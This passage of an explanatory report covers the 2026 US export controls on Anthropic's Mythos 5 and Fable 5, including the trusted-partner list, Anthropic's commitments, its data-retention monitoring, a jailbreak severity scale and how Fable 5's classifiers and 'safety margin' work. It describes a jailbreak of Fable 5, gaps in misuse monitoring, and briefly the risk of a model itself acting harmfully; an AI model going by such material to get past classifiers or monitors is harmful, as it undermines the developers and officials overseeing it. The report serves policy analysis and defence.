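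The supply-chain label and Lutnick's list do not formally contradict each other, because the Defense Department was judging Anthropic as a supplier and Lutnick was judging who could safely receive its model. But a large defense contractor could be in Annex A, and so have Commerce's approval to use Mythos 5, while the Pentagon wanted its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

#### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

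The NSA's loss of access shows how an order about foreigners could affect an American agency. Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site, reported on June 23 that parts of the agency had lost Mythos 5. One person familiar with the matter said some analysts learned on Friday, June 19, that they would lose the model. A second said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

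The story attributes this to the export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from everyone. It also cites a post by The Economist's defense editor, who had spoken to a US official. The official said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. At least for this work, the agency therefore seems to have depended on the same program as Anthropic's corporate partners.

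Nextgov's headline suggests a different cause. As linked in Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), it places the loss "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute". The Pentagon's label is unlikely to be the main reason, because the NSA kept using Mythos Preview after the department applied the label. A more recent national security directive, issued on June 5, is harder to rule out. According to Chatham House, it required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and Anthropic has such limits. But neither of the people quoted in the Nextgov story blamed the directive.

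Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 on June 12, but the analysts heard a week later that they *would* lose it. The NSA may have had a separate arrangement that lasted longer, or it may have been slow to tell its staff.

As with American companies, the controls did not legally require Anthropic to cut off US citizens working for the NSA in the United States. Nobody has reported whether Annex A restored the agency's access.

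The loss affected security work that the government considered important. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said the NSA's director told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been using the model in an authorized test to look for weaknesses in its own networks.

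### What "trusted" could mean without published criteria

Officials appear to have drawn the list mostly from Glasswing's American members, then narrowed it in a way they have not disclosed. Anthropic had already vetted those organizations, which would explain how the government could approve more than 100 of them within two weeks. This inference depends heavily on the single source Reuters cited for the overlap with Glasswing.

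Trusted partners probably had to be American. Every description of the group that mentions nationality describes it as from the US, and the controls were aimed at foreign access. The Next Web similarly argued that, among Mythos Preview partners, American firms kept access and ENISA was excluded because of the export rule, not merit. But being American was not enough, because some American Glasswing partners were still waiting on June 30. Any nationality requirement also applied to organizations rather than individuals, since Lutnick exempted the listed organizations' foreign employees.

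Anthropic's description of the group supports the idea that partners were chosen for their importance to infrastructure, but Lutnick did not use that description in any published passage of his letter. The criterion also resembles the one Anthropic had used for Glasswing, so it may reflect where the candidates came from more than how officials chose among them. The list excluded European power grids and hospital systems, which can be as important as American ones. CISA's lack of access in April is another reason for doubt, because few agencies have a stronger claim to defend infrastructure. However, Anthropic may have had other reasons for leaving CISA out, and the agency may have gained access by June.

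For a model that attackers want to steal, "trusted" would most naturally mean having good security. Each new Glasswing partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. In April, unauthorized users reached Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident database. An organization's own security may therefore not be enough if its suppliers are careless. No published account says that the Commerce Department inspected the listed organizations. If security was part of its test, the department probably relied on Anthropic's earlier checks.

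An existing relationship with Anthropic seems to have helped, since many of the approved companies were in Glasswing and Anthropic spoke of "restoring" their access. But it did not guarantee approval. SK Telecom had one of the closest relationships of any partner, yet Anthropic removed it as soon as the White House asked. *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and later raised its total commitment to around $200 million. The 2023 investment came with a partnership to build an AI model for telecommunications companies.

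The SK Telecom case also suggests that officials considered ties to China, which would fit the government's stated fear of diversion to Chinese military intelligence. But they are very unlikely to have excluded every company with business in China, because the list included many Fortune 500 companies, and many large American corporations earn far more there than SK Telecom's $1.9 million. Either officials worried more about a foreign conglomerate's ownership and investments than about its sales in China, or they judged American companies more leniently.

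## What Anthropic promised and who monitors use

In approving the trusted partners, Lutnick relied on work Anthropic had already done and on a promise about its future conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report of more than 300 pages on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covers the safeguards in place when the company released the models on June 9. The promises appear in Lutnick's letters of June 26 and June 30 and in a list Anthropic published on June 30. Whether anyone checks how the partners use Mythos 5 is a separate question, and the main source on user monitoring is Anthropic's data retention rules.

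No public document shows that the US government monitors what the trusted partners do with the model. Anthropic's rules provide for keeping records of the partners' use for at least 30 days and scanning those records for signs of harm. The company has also promised to tell the government about malicious activity.

### Safeguards that existed before the letters

Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5, so the choice of users became the main protection. In the system card, Anthropic described the model as available only to "vetted partners that defend critical global software infrastructure".

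Anthropic's tests indicate what a partner's employee could do with Mythos 5. In one, the company gave the model a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to develop a working exploit from them. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, which answers cybersecurity questions for Fable 5 users, succeeded in 8.8%. The test setup lacked some of the browser's normal defenses, so the exploits might not work on an ordinary computer. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests with the safeguards off, partly because partners receive the model that way.

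A partner's engineers may have good reason to request the same things an attacker would. Anthropic classes exploit development and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) as "high-risk dual use". It aims to block such requests in Fable 5 because honest work and an attack differ only in who is doing it and with whose permission. For Mythos 5, Anthropic largely settled those two questions in advance by vetting the organization.

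The partners also signed agreements with Anthropic that do not appear to be public. The agreements included confidentiality protections that the partners had asked for, according to a statement in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic later confirmed that partners could tell each other, the authorities and the public about security flaws they found using the model. It is not publicly known whether partners must also report employees who misuse the model.

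During the two weeks of talks with the government, Anthropic built a new classifier for Fable 5. The company has not described any new restriction on what trusted partners could ask Mythos 5 to do.

### The promises in Lutnick's letters

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios. This is the only promise by Anthropic in the passages reporters quoted. Protocols and standards could be anything from test procedures to rules for handling a reported jailbreak. "Releases" is potentially more important, because it could mean that Anthropic would notify officials of a launch or that officials would help decide whether and when it happened. None of the quoted passages requires Anthropic to monitor the trusted partners or report on them.

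Lutnick recorded more commitments in the June 30 letter withdrawing the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from a copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity to the government. Spencer Fane lists the same three in slightly different words.

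This list of commitments may be incomplete. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, quotes Lutnick as introducing the first commitment with "among other things", and Spencer Fane wrote that the specific terms remain undisclosed.

The second commitment is broader than the June 26 one, which covered only the two models under control. By June 30, Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on models it had not yet released and no export order covered.

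Only the third commitment clearly concerns how people use the models, and the published accounts leave its main terms unspecified. "Malicious activity" could include a trusted partner's employee attacking another company, a Fable 5 customer trying to get around the safeguards, or an outsider trying to steal the model. The accounts do not give a deadline for reports, name the agency that receives them, or specify whether Anthropic must identify the user.

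This promise does not appear in the quoted parts of the June 26 letter. Anthropic may have made it by then, but the public record does not show that Lutnick made reporting a condition of the trusted partners' access.

### The power to bring back the controls

In a post on X, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to BIS's new evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the last paragraph of the letter, he wrote that the Commerce Department could reconsider its decision and require licenses again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to "adhere to its commitments", Spencer Fane reports. On June 26, he had given only changed circumstances as grounds for adjusting the license requirements.

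Suppose Anthropic learned that a partner's employee had used Mythos 5 in an attack, spent ten days investigating and then told the government. Without a published deadline, Anthropic could not know in advance whether officials would consider this prompt or far too slow. If the department decided that the company had broken its promise, it could send another is-informed letter with immediate effect, and Anthropic might again have to shut out everyone.

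The law firm Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and provided no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. It adds that the arrangement binds only Anthropic, which leaves other AI developers without knowing what the government expects of them. Customers have no protection either, since the department imposed and lifted the controls without consulting the businesses that depended on the models. The firm advises those customers to sign contracts that require AI suppliers to notify them of any pending export action.

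The objection fairly describes the published terms, but deleting the clause would not solve the problem. Even without it, BIS could send a new is-informed letter, and its head has said that the June letter needed no interagency review. The clause adds pressure on Anthropic to keep its promises. The company might otherwise have treated cooperation on future models as a matter of goodwill, but now it could lose the right to sell its best models abroad if it fails to cooperate.

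If a jailbreak gave every Fable 5 customer the full abilities of Mythos 5, a delay of even a few days could be harmful, which is a reason to let officials act before holding a hearing. It does not explain why the government could not give its reasons and allow a review afterwards. Anthropic asked for something similar on June 30, when it wrote that government involvement in AI releases requires "a durable, transparent process" and that the rules should apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

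### Anthropic's own four commitments

On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic published four commitments to the government. It described them as a combination of existing work and new proposals, not as the terms of his letter. The company had been testing models with government partners for nearly two years. Over the previous ten weeks it had also worked with several agencies, including the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director, on the approach behind the June 2 executive order.

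Anthropic's first commitment is to give selected government partners a new model and its safeguards before a broad release, when the model "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The partners can then measure what the model can do and try to defeat the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic did not say how long the partners would have or what would happen if they found a problem, and it did not promise to wait for their approval.

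Under the second, Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and quickly notify the appropriate officials. It will also share any new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them. It will send officials its reports on cyber threats before publishing them, and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June 2 order created.

The third promise covers joint research on AI security, for which Anthropic will set up dedicated teams and provide "significant" computing power. The fourth is to work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

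Spencer Fane treats Anthropic's announcement as supplying the operational detail behind Lutnick's letter. The announcement and the letter overlap but differ in places, as the table shows.

| Subject | June 26 letter, as quoted | June 30 letter, as reported | Anthropic's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and protocols | Work with the government on both | Cooperate on current and future models | Work toward a voluntary standard for the industry |
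| Security risks | No commitment quoted | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns |
| Reports to the government | No commitment quoted | Report malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns |
| Government access before release | Perhaps part of "releases" | Perhaps part of the protocols | Early access to models and safeguards |
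| Joint research | No commitment quoted | No commitment reported | Staff, computing power and expertise |

In Sobhan's account, Anthropic must report "any" malicious activity, which would include a single employee misusing the model once. Anthropic's promise covers "significant" jailbreaks and misuse "patterns", so Anthropic could handle an isolated case privately. Spencer Fane's summary of the letter does not include the word "any", and without the letter's exact text it is hard to tell how much the requirement and the promise differ.

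It is also unclear which promises Lutnick means when he writes of Anthropic failing to keep "its commitments". The phrase most naturally refers to the commitments he lists in the letter, but he wrote "among other things", so officials could argue that it also covers promises made in the talks or in public. For example, if Anthropic provided less computing power for research than the government expected, officials might call that a breach even though no published account of the letter mentions computing power.

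### Who could notice misuse by a partner

If an engineer at an approved bank wrote an exploit with Mythos 5 and used it to break into another company's systems, the bank, Anthropic and the government would each have a different chance of noticing.

The bank can best judge what the engineer is doing because it knows who the engineer is, which systems the job involves and whether anyone authorized the test. It can also keep its own logs. Anthropic requires partners to meet security standards before they get access, but it has not published them. The standards may require partners to supervise their own staff, or they may only cover keeping outsiders away from the model. Outsiders had already reached Mythos through a contractor in April.

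#### What Anthropic keeps and reviews

Anthropic can see what the engineer asks and what the model answers. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic said it would keep 30 days of traffic from all models of that class, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to use the data to train new models or for any other purpose unrelated to safety.

The change mainly affected business customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers. They had to give it up in any workspace where they wanted to use the new models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, a spying or extortion campaign might consist of questions that are harmless individually.

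The company uses "covered models" here for its own category, which differs from Lutnick's "Covered Models". By November 2026 the company's category contained six models, including later versions of Mythos and Fable.

Automated systems check the stored data for harmful content. By default nobody at Anthropic can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after the automated systems flag it. Each time they do, the access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

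These rules apply to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and none is specific to Project Glasswing. Anthropic has since loosened them for some Fable customers. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention, and a later system will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic has not announced either option for the Mythos models.

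Retention gives Anthropic a real chance of catching the engineer, but the system has weaknesses. The first is that partners' legitimate work looks much like an attack. According to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2. A system that flagged every exploit would overwhelm reviewers with ordinary security work. To identify the engineer's exploit, Anthropic would need some sign that the target belonged to someone else, and an engineer who copied the target's software into a test environment might leave no such sign.

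Anthropic also sees only what passes through the model, so it would not see the engineer run the finished exploit from another computer. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it is far less able to monitor use by third parties than use within the company, and rated such monitoring a "weak" protection. It was discussing the risk that the model itself might act harmfully, not human misuse, but the admission still seems relevant because both problems depend on how much Anthropic can see of a customer's work.

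Anthropic wrote in the same document of its "limited visibility into government use", in a passage about testing models for hidden tampering. The approved institutions reportedly included government agencies, so some trusted partners may be among the users Anthropic can observe least.

When a customer uses one of these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's equivalent service, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. The published rules do not specify how Anthropic reviews it there. Both companies belong to Glasswing, and if Amazon used Mythos 5 through Bedrock, it would hold the records of its own use.

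#### What the government can see

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines models and their safeguards. It could find that Mythos 5 can write the engineer's exploit, but nothing published suggests that it receives partners' prompts or could link the exploit to the bank.

Other agencies would mostly depend on Anthropic. If the company's systems flagged the engineer and reviewers concluded the activity was malicious, Anthropic would have to report it under the June 30 commitments. If the systems missed it or the reviewers considered it legitimate, the government would probably learn of the attack from the victim, as with any other break-in. The clearinghouse in the June 2 order would help little, because it deals with software flaws, not the people who exploit them.

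The government was more involved in deciding who received access. At the launch, Anthropic said it planned to add Mythos 5 users "in consultation with the US government", and Lutnick later approved the list of partners himself. Officials may have privately arranged some supervision with Anthropic or individual partners, but the public evidence suggests that the government helps choose the users and Anthropic monitors them.

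#### Products that hide the model

Anthropic later began offering Mythos 5 in a form that is easier to police. The company wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on August 21, that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model. It was working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair for a flaw, so customers cannot ask them to write an exploit.

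Anthropic said that it and its partners both had measures to keep the model within its intended task. Partners therefore help prevent abuse by their own customers, at least in these products. But the organizations approved in June generally had direct access, which Anthropic considers the riskiest kind, and the August announcement does not describe how anyone supervises that access.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

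Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was. The company proposed a severity scale on June 30 and published a draft in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners. The government could use the scale to help define which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to report and which might justify new controls, but there is no public sign that the Commerce Department has adopted it.

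The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for results at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speed up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
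- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

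The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The assessor may raise the final level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, or a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples of jailbreak ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, like those in tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

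The result also depends on when the assessment takes place. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have given attackers something new. The same finding today would score zero for capability gain, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

#### Applying the scale to the June report

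After the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an exploit, all eight models Anthropic tested, including the small and relatively old Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

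| Measure | How the June report might score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's results, since weaker public models could do the same |
| Breadth | Above zero for finding flaws, because it worked on several; exploit code appeared in only one case |
| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain; the technique was simple, but a demonstration is not a finished attack |
| Discoverability | Uncertain; Amazon did not publish the technique, but others might have found it easily |

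The jailbreak is CJS-0 on these results because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. None of the listed reasons to raise the level clearly applies, since Anthropic described the flaws as minor and soon had a way to block the technique.

The zero for capability gain matters because the other three measures count only if the report scores at least one point there. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that Anthropic officials told the administration the jailbreak was relatively simple. That supported their argument that the finding was unremarkable, but simplicity would tend to raise the scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability. If an assessor gave the report even one point for capability gain, its level could be higher.

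There are reasons to question the zero. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the results in the report, which is a narrower question than whether the technique could have drawn anything more dangerous out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models and reached only into a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. If so, the technique could not have drawn out anything more dangerous. But Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much help it received, and a flaw is much easier to find when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code.

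Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in a low rating, and it chose the models for comparison, ran the tests and helped to write the scale. The outside opinion most favorable to it came from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the official reaction seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon had found. She is independent of Anthropic, but she got the report from the company. Other testers could check the central claim fairly easily by giving the same task to the public models Anthropic named. The government has not published a competing assessment.

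#### Who should decide how serious a jailbreak is

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the severity of the June jailbreak as contested and proposes that the government judge how serious jailbreaks are. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from different companies and rate the danger. Officials would then choose a response to match, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. Three of the four measures the paper suggests resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, which Anthropic does not score separately, is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.

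Having the government reproduce jailbreaks would remove Anthropic's conflict of interest but might introduce another, because the NSA uses Mythos models and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June controls.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a jailbreak scale run by the companies under assessment will have trouble winning trust, and suggests moving it to a neutral industry body such as OWASP, a software security group. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's proposal. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's own project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, as the article discloses, and so has a stake in the outcome.

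The article also finds that the four measures in Anthropic's scale do not account for how a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's computer systems than in a customer service chatbot.

Anthropic has made it easier for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The program does not pay researchers and covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock, but it did not give that team the job of monitoring how customers or trusted partners use the models.

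The severity scale would rarely help with a trusted partner either. Partners receive Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity blocks removed, so an employee would not need a jailbreak to misuse it for hacking.

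## How trusted-partner access differs from general availability

Customers around the world regained access to Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, the day after Lutnick withdrew the export controls. Claude Mythos 5 had come back only for the American organizations he approved on June 26. The two products share an underlying model, and by July neither needed an export license, but they still differed in who could buy them and what the model would do for a buyer.

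### What general availability means

A model is generally available when any customer can get it by accepting the ordinary terms and paying the listed price. The developer does not select individual customers or ask about their projects. Fable 5 is generally available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, businesses can buy it on an Enterprise plan, and developers can access it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

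General availability still comes with conditions. Anthropic sells only in countries on a published list, as tbreak (2026) explained when a later version came out. Customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy and, by default, let the company keep their traffic for 30 days. The later Fable 5.1 carries extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers get it, according to AWS (2026). When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until July 7, and after that they had to use credits.

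The table compares Fable 5 from July 1 with Mythos 5 between June 26 and June 30, when Lutnick's list had legal force.

| | Mythos 5 under the June 26 letter | Fable 5 from July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects users | Lutnick, through Annex A; Anthropic could apparently still turn a listed organization away | Nobody selects them by name |
| Who may use it | More than 100 companies and institutions | Subscribers on paid plans and developers |
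| Nationality | Organizations apparently all American; their foreign employees included | No citizenship requirement, but only in countries Anthropic serves |
| Safeguards in the model | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying of the model |
| Permitted purposes | Defensive cybersecurity under Project Glasswing; reporters quoted no purpose limit from the letter | Anything the usage policy allows |
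| Where it is sold | Not on open sale; Anthropic set up each approved organization | Anthropic's own apps and platform first, then the three large cloud services |
| Who can withdraw it | Lutnick, by changing the list, or Anthropic | Anthropic; the Commerce Department could force it to by requiring licenses again |

The price was the same. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both models, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

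### Choosing users or restricting answers

A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might ask for the same exploit in the same words. Anthropic tries to block both requests on Fable 5, but on Mythos 5 it serves the hospital and tries to keep the gang from becoming a customer.

Most Fable customers lose little from the blocking. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered it, and the company said Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. But that figure is an average over all customers, and a penetration tester could trigger the blocking in nearly every session.

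Selecting users denies the model to organizations that need it as much as those on the list. Vetting is also slower than having software check each request. This matters because Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of defenders would need tools of this kind.

The two methods also fail differently. Almost anyone can become a Fable 5 customer, and any customer who learns a working jailbreak can use it. A dishonest employee at a Mythos 5 partner needs no jailbreak, but far fewer people have access, and Anthropic knows which organizations they work for. In either case, there may be little time to react. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

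Anthropic's public view of whether safeguards were adequate seemed to change within days. On May 28 it announced "swift progress" on safeguards that would let it release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built the robust safeguards it needed and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for a general release.

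These statements conflict less than they appear to. In the June 2 post, Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards "both strong and precise enough", since cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic admitted that they were not precise. To release the model sooner, it had tuned them in a way that also caught many harmless requests.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

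Fable 5's safety classifiers check both the customer's request and the model's output. When they trigger a fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells the user.

The classifiers cover three areas. In cybersecurity, they screen for exploit writing and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic at first sent most requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. The third area is distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

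The fallback to Opus 4.8 gives the customer an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. It is also less dangerous than letting Fable 5 answer. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit about a tenth as often as Mythos 5. Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

#### The safety margin

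Anthropic describes requests as ranging from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because defenders and attackers both do it, while building a chain of exploits is harmful. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block both. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some neighboring requests that are probably benign as well, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

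The classifier's wide margin limits the damage from many jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past it reaches requests that were unlikely to be harmful anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behavior, are more serious, and universal ones are worse still. On June 30, the company classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

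That judgment is a little generous to the Amazon finding, which Anthropic placed within the safety margin. The technique got the model to identify vulnerabilities, which Anthropic gives as an example of an ambiguous request, and in one case to produce code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak allows some ambiguous behavior, so the label is defensible, but the finding seems to have gone beyond the safety margin.

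#### Tests before and after the shutdown

Before the launch, government and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models' safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defenses, and tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the requests.

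This partner's test used single messages, so it provides weaker evidence about attackers who spread a request over a long conversation or split it into innocent-looking pieces. In Anthropic's own tests of longer hacking tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress.

The classifier that Anthropic trained during the shutdown blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique, which an attacker would presumably try next.

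The improvement made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Anthropic said the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the extra fallbacks to Opus 4.8 as temporary while Anthropic refined the safeguards.

The strongest endorsement came from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which Anthropic said had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong." Anthropic did not include the tests behind that verdict. The verdict covered both the old and new safeguards, so the department's specialists apparently thought highly of protections that other officials had considered inadequate two weeks earlier. The specialists may have been judging the whole system rather than this one gap in it.

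Anthropic later loosened the restrictions on its public model. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, is allowed to identify vulnerabilities in source code, tbreak reported, but it still blocks penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with Fable 5. In June, researchers had needed a jailbreak to make the public model find flaws in code. Less than three months later, Anthropic offered much the same ability as a normal feature, which supports its claim that this part of the Amazon finding was routine. The exploit demonstration would apparently still be blocked.

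### Why Mythos 5 stayed restricted after June 30

From June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a license under Lutnick's order to give Mythos 5 to anyone, in the United States or abroad. But it restored access only for the organizations Lutnick had approved on June 26, and was still coordinating with the government about its other Glasswing partners.

On June 9, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to every existing user of Mythos Preview, including foreign users, but it did not do so in July. Some news reports missed this difference. MeriTalk wrote that the decision restored global access to both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that Anthropic had effectively returned to the situation before the government intervened, which is true of the basic design of a restricted Mythos and a public Fable.

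Mythos 5 did not go on general sale because of Anthropic's own policy. The company had restricted Mythos models since April, two months before any export control, and offered the rest of the model's abilities to the public through Fable 5. Ending the license requirement did not make Mythos 5 any safer to sell openly, and Anthropic would probably have kept it restricted even if Lutnick had never written a letter.

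The policy does not explain why foreign Glasswing partners had to wait. Anthropic had already vetted them and invited them to upgrade, and the law no longer prevented them from doing so. The reason must therefore be an agreement with the government or Anthropic's caution about how officials would react.

There is some evidence for an agreement. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and adding a partner could count as a release. Even before the controls, it had said it would expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government", though consultation in the ordinary sense would have left the final decision with Anthropic. No published version of its commitments includes a promise to serve only American organizations or to get approval for each new partner.

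Caution could have had the same effect without any agreement. The Commerce Department had warned that it might require licenses again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had dropped SK Telecom when the White House asked, but Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and the government then imposed the controls. After that, Anthropic had good reason to wait for officials to agree before it turned Mythos 5 back on in Seoul or Berlin, even if nobody could have fined it for going ahead.

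An unwritten understanding seems the most likely explanation, but outsiders cannot easily tell one from simple caution. For a foreign partner, the result was in one way worse than the June 12 order. Under that order, Anthropic could at least apply for a license to serve a German utility, however poor its chances. In July there was nothing to apply for, and neither Anthropic nor the government had published what the utility would have to show to get access.

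### Access to Mythos from July to December 2026

American companies were the first to confirm that they had the model. On July 28, SonicWall (2026), a network security company in Milpitas, California, announced that it belonged to Project Glasswing and was testing Mythos 5 for defensive work. It may have been on Lutnick's list, or it may have received access later.

In August, Anthropic let many more customers benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. It began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, its tool for finding flaws in a company's own code. The tool was in public beta for Enterprise customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. A customer selects code and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every fix, and the customer cannot give Mythos 5 its own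 instructions. Anthropic controlled the model here by fixing the task in advance, a third method that falls between choosing the users and blocking the answers.

Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand direct access through Glasswing. It gave priority to organizations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

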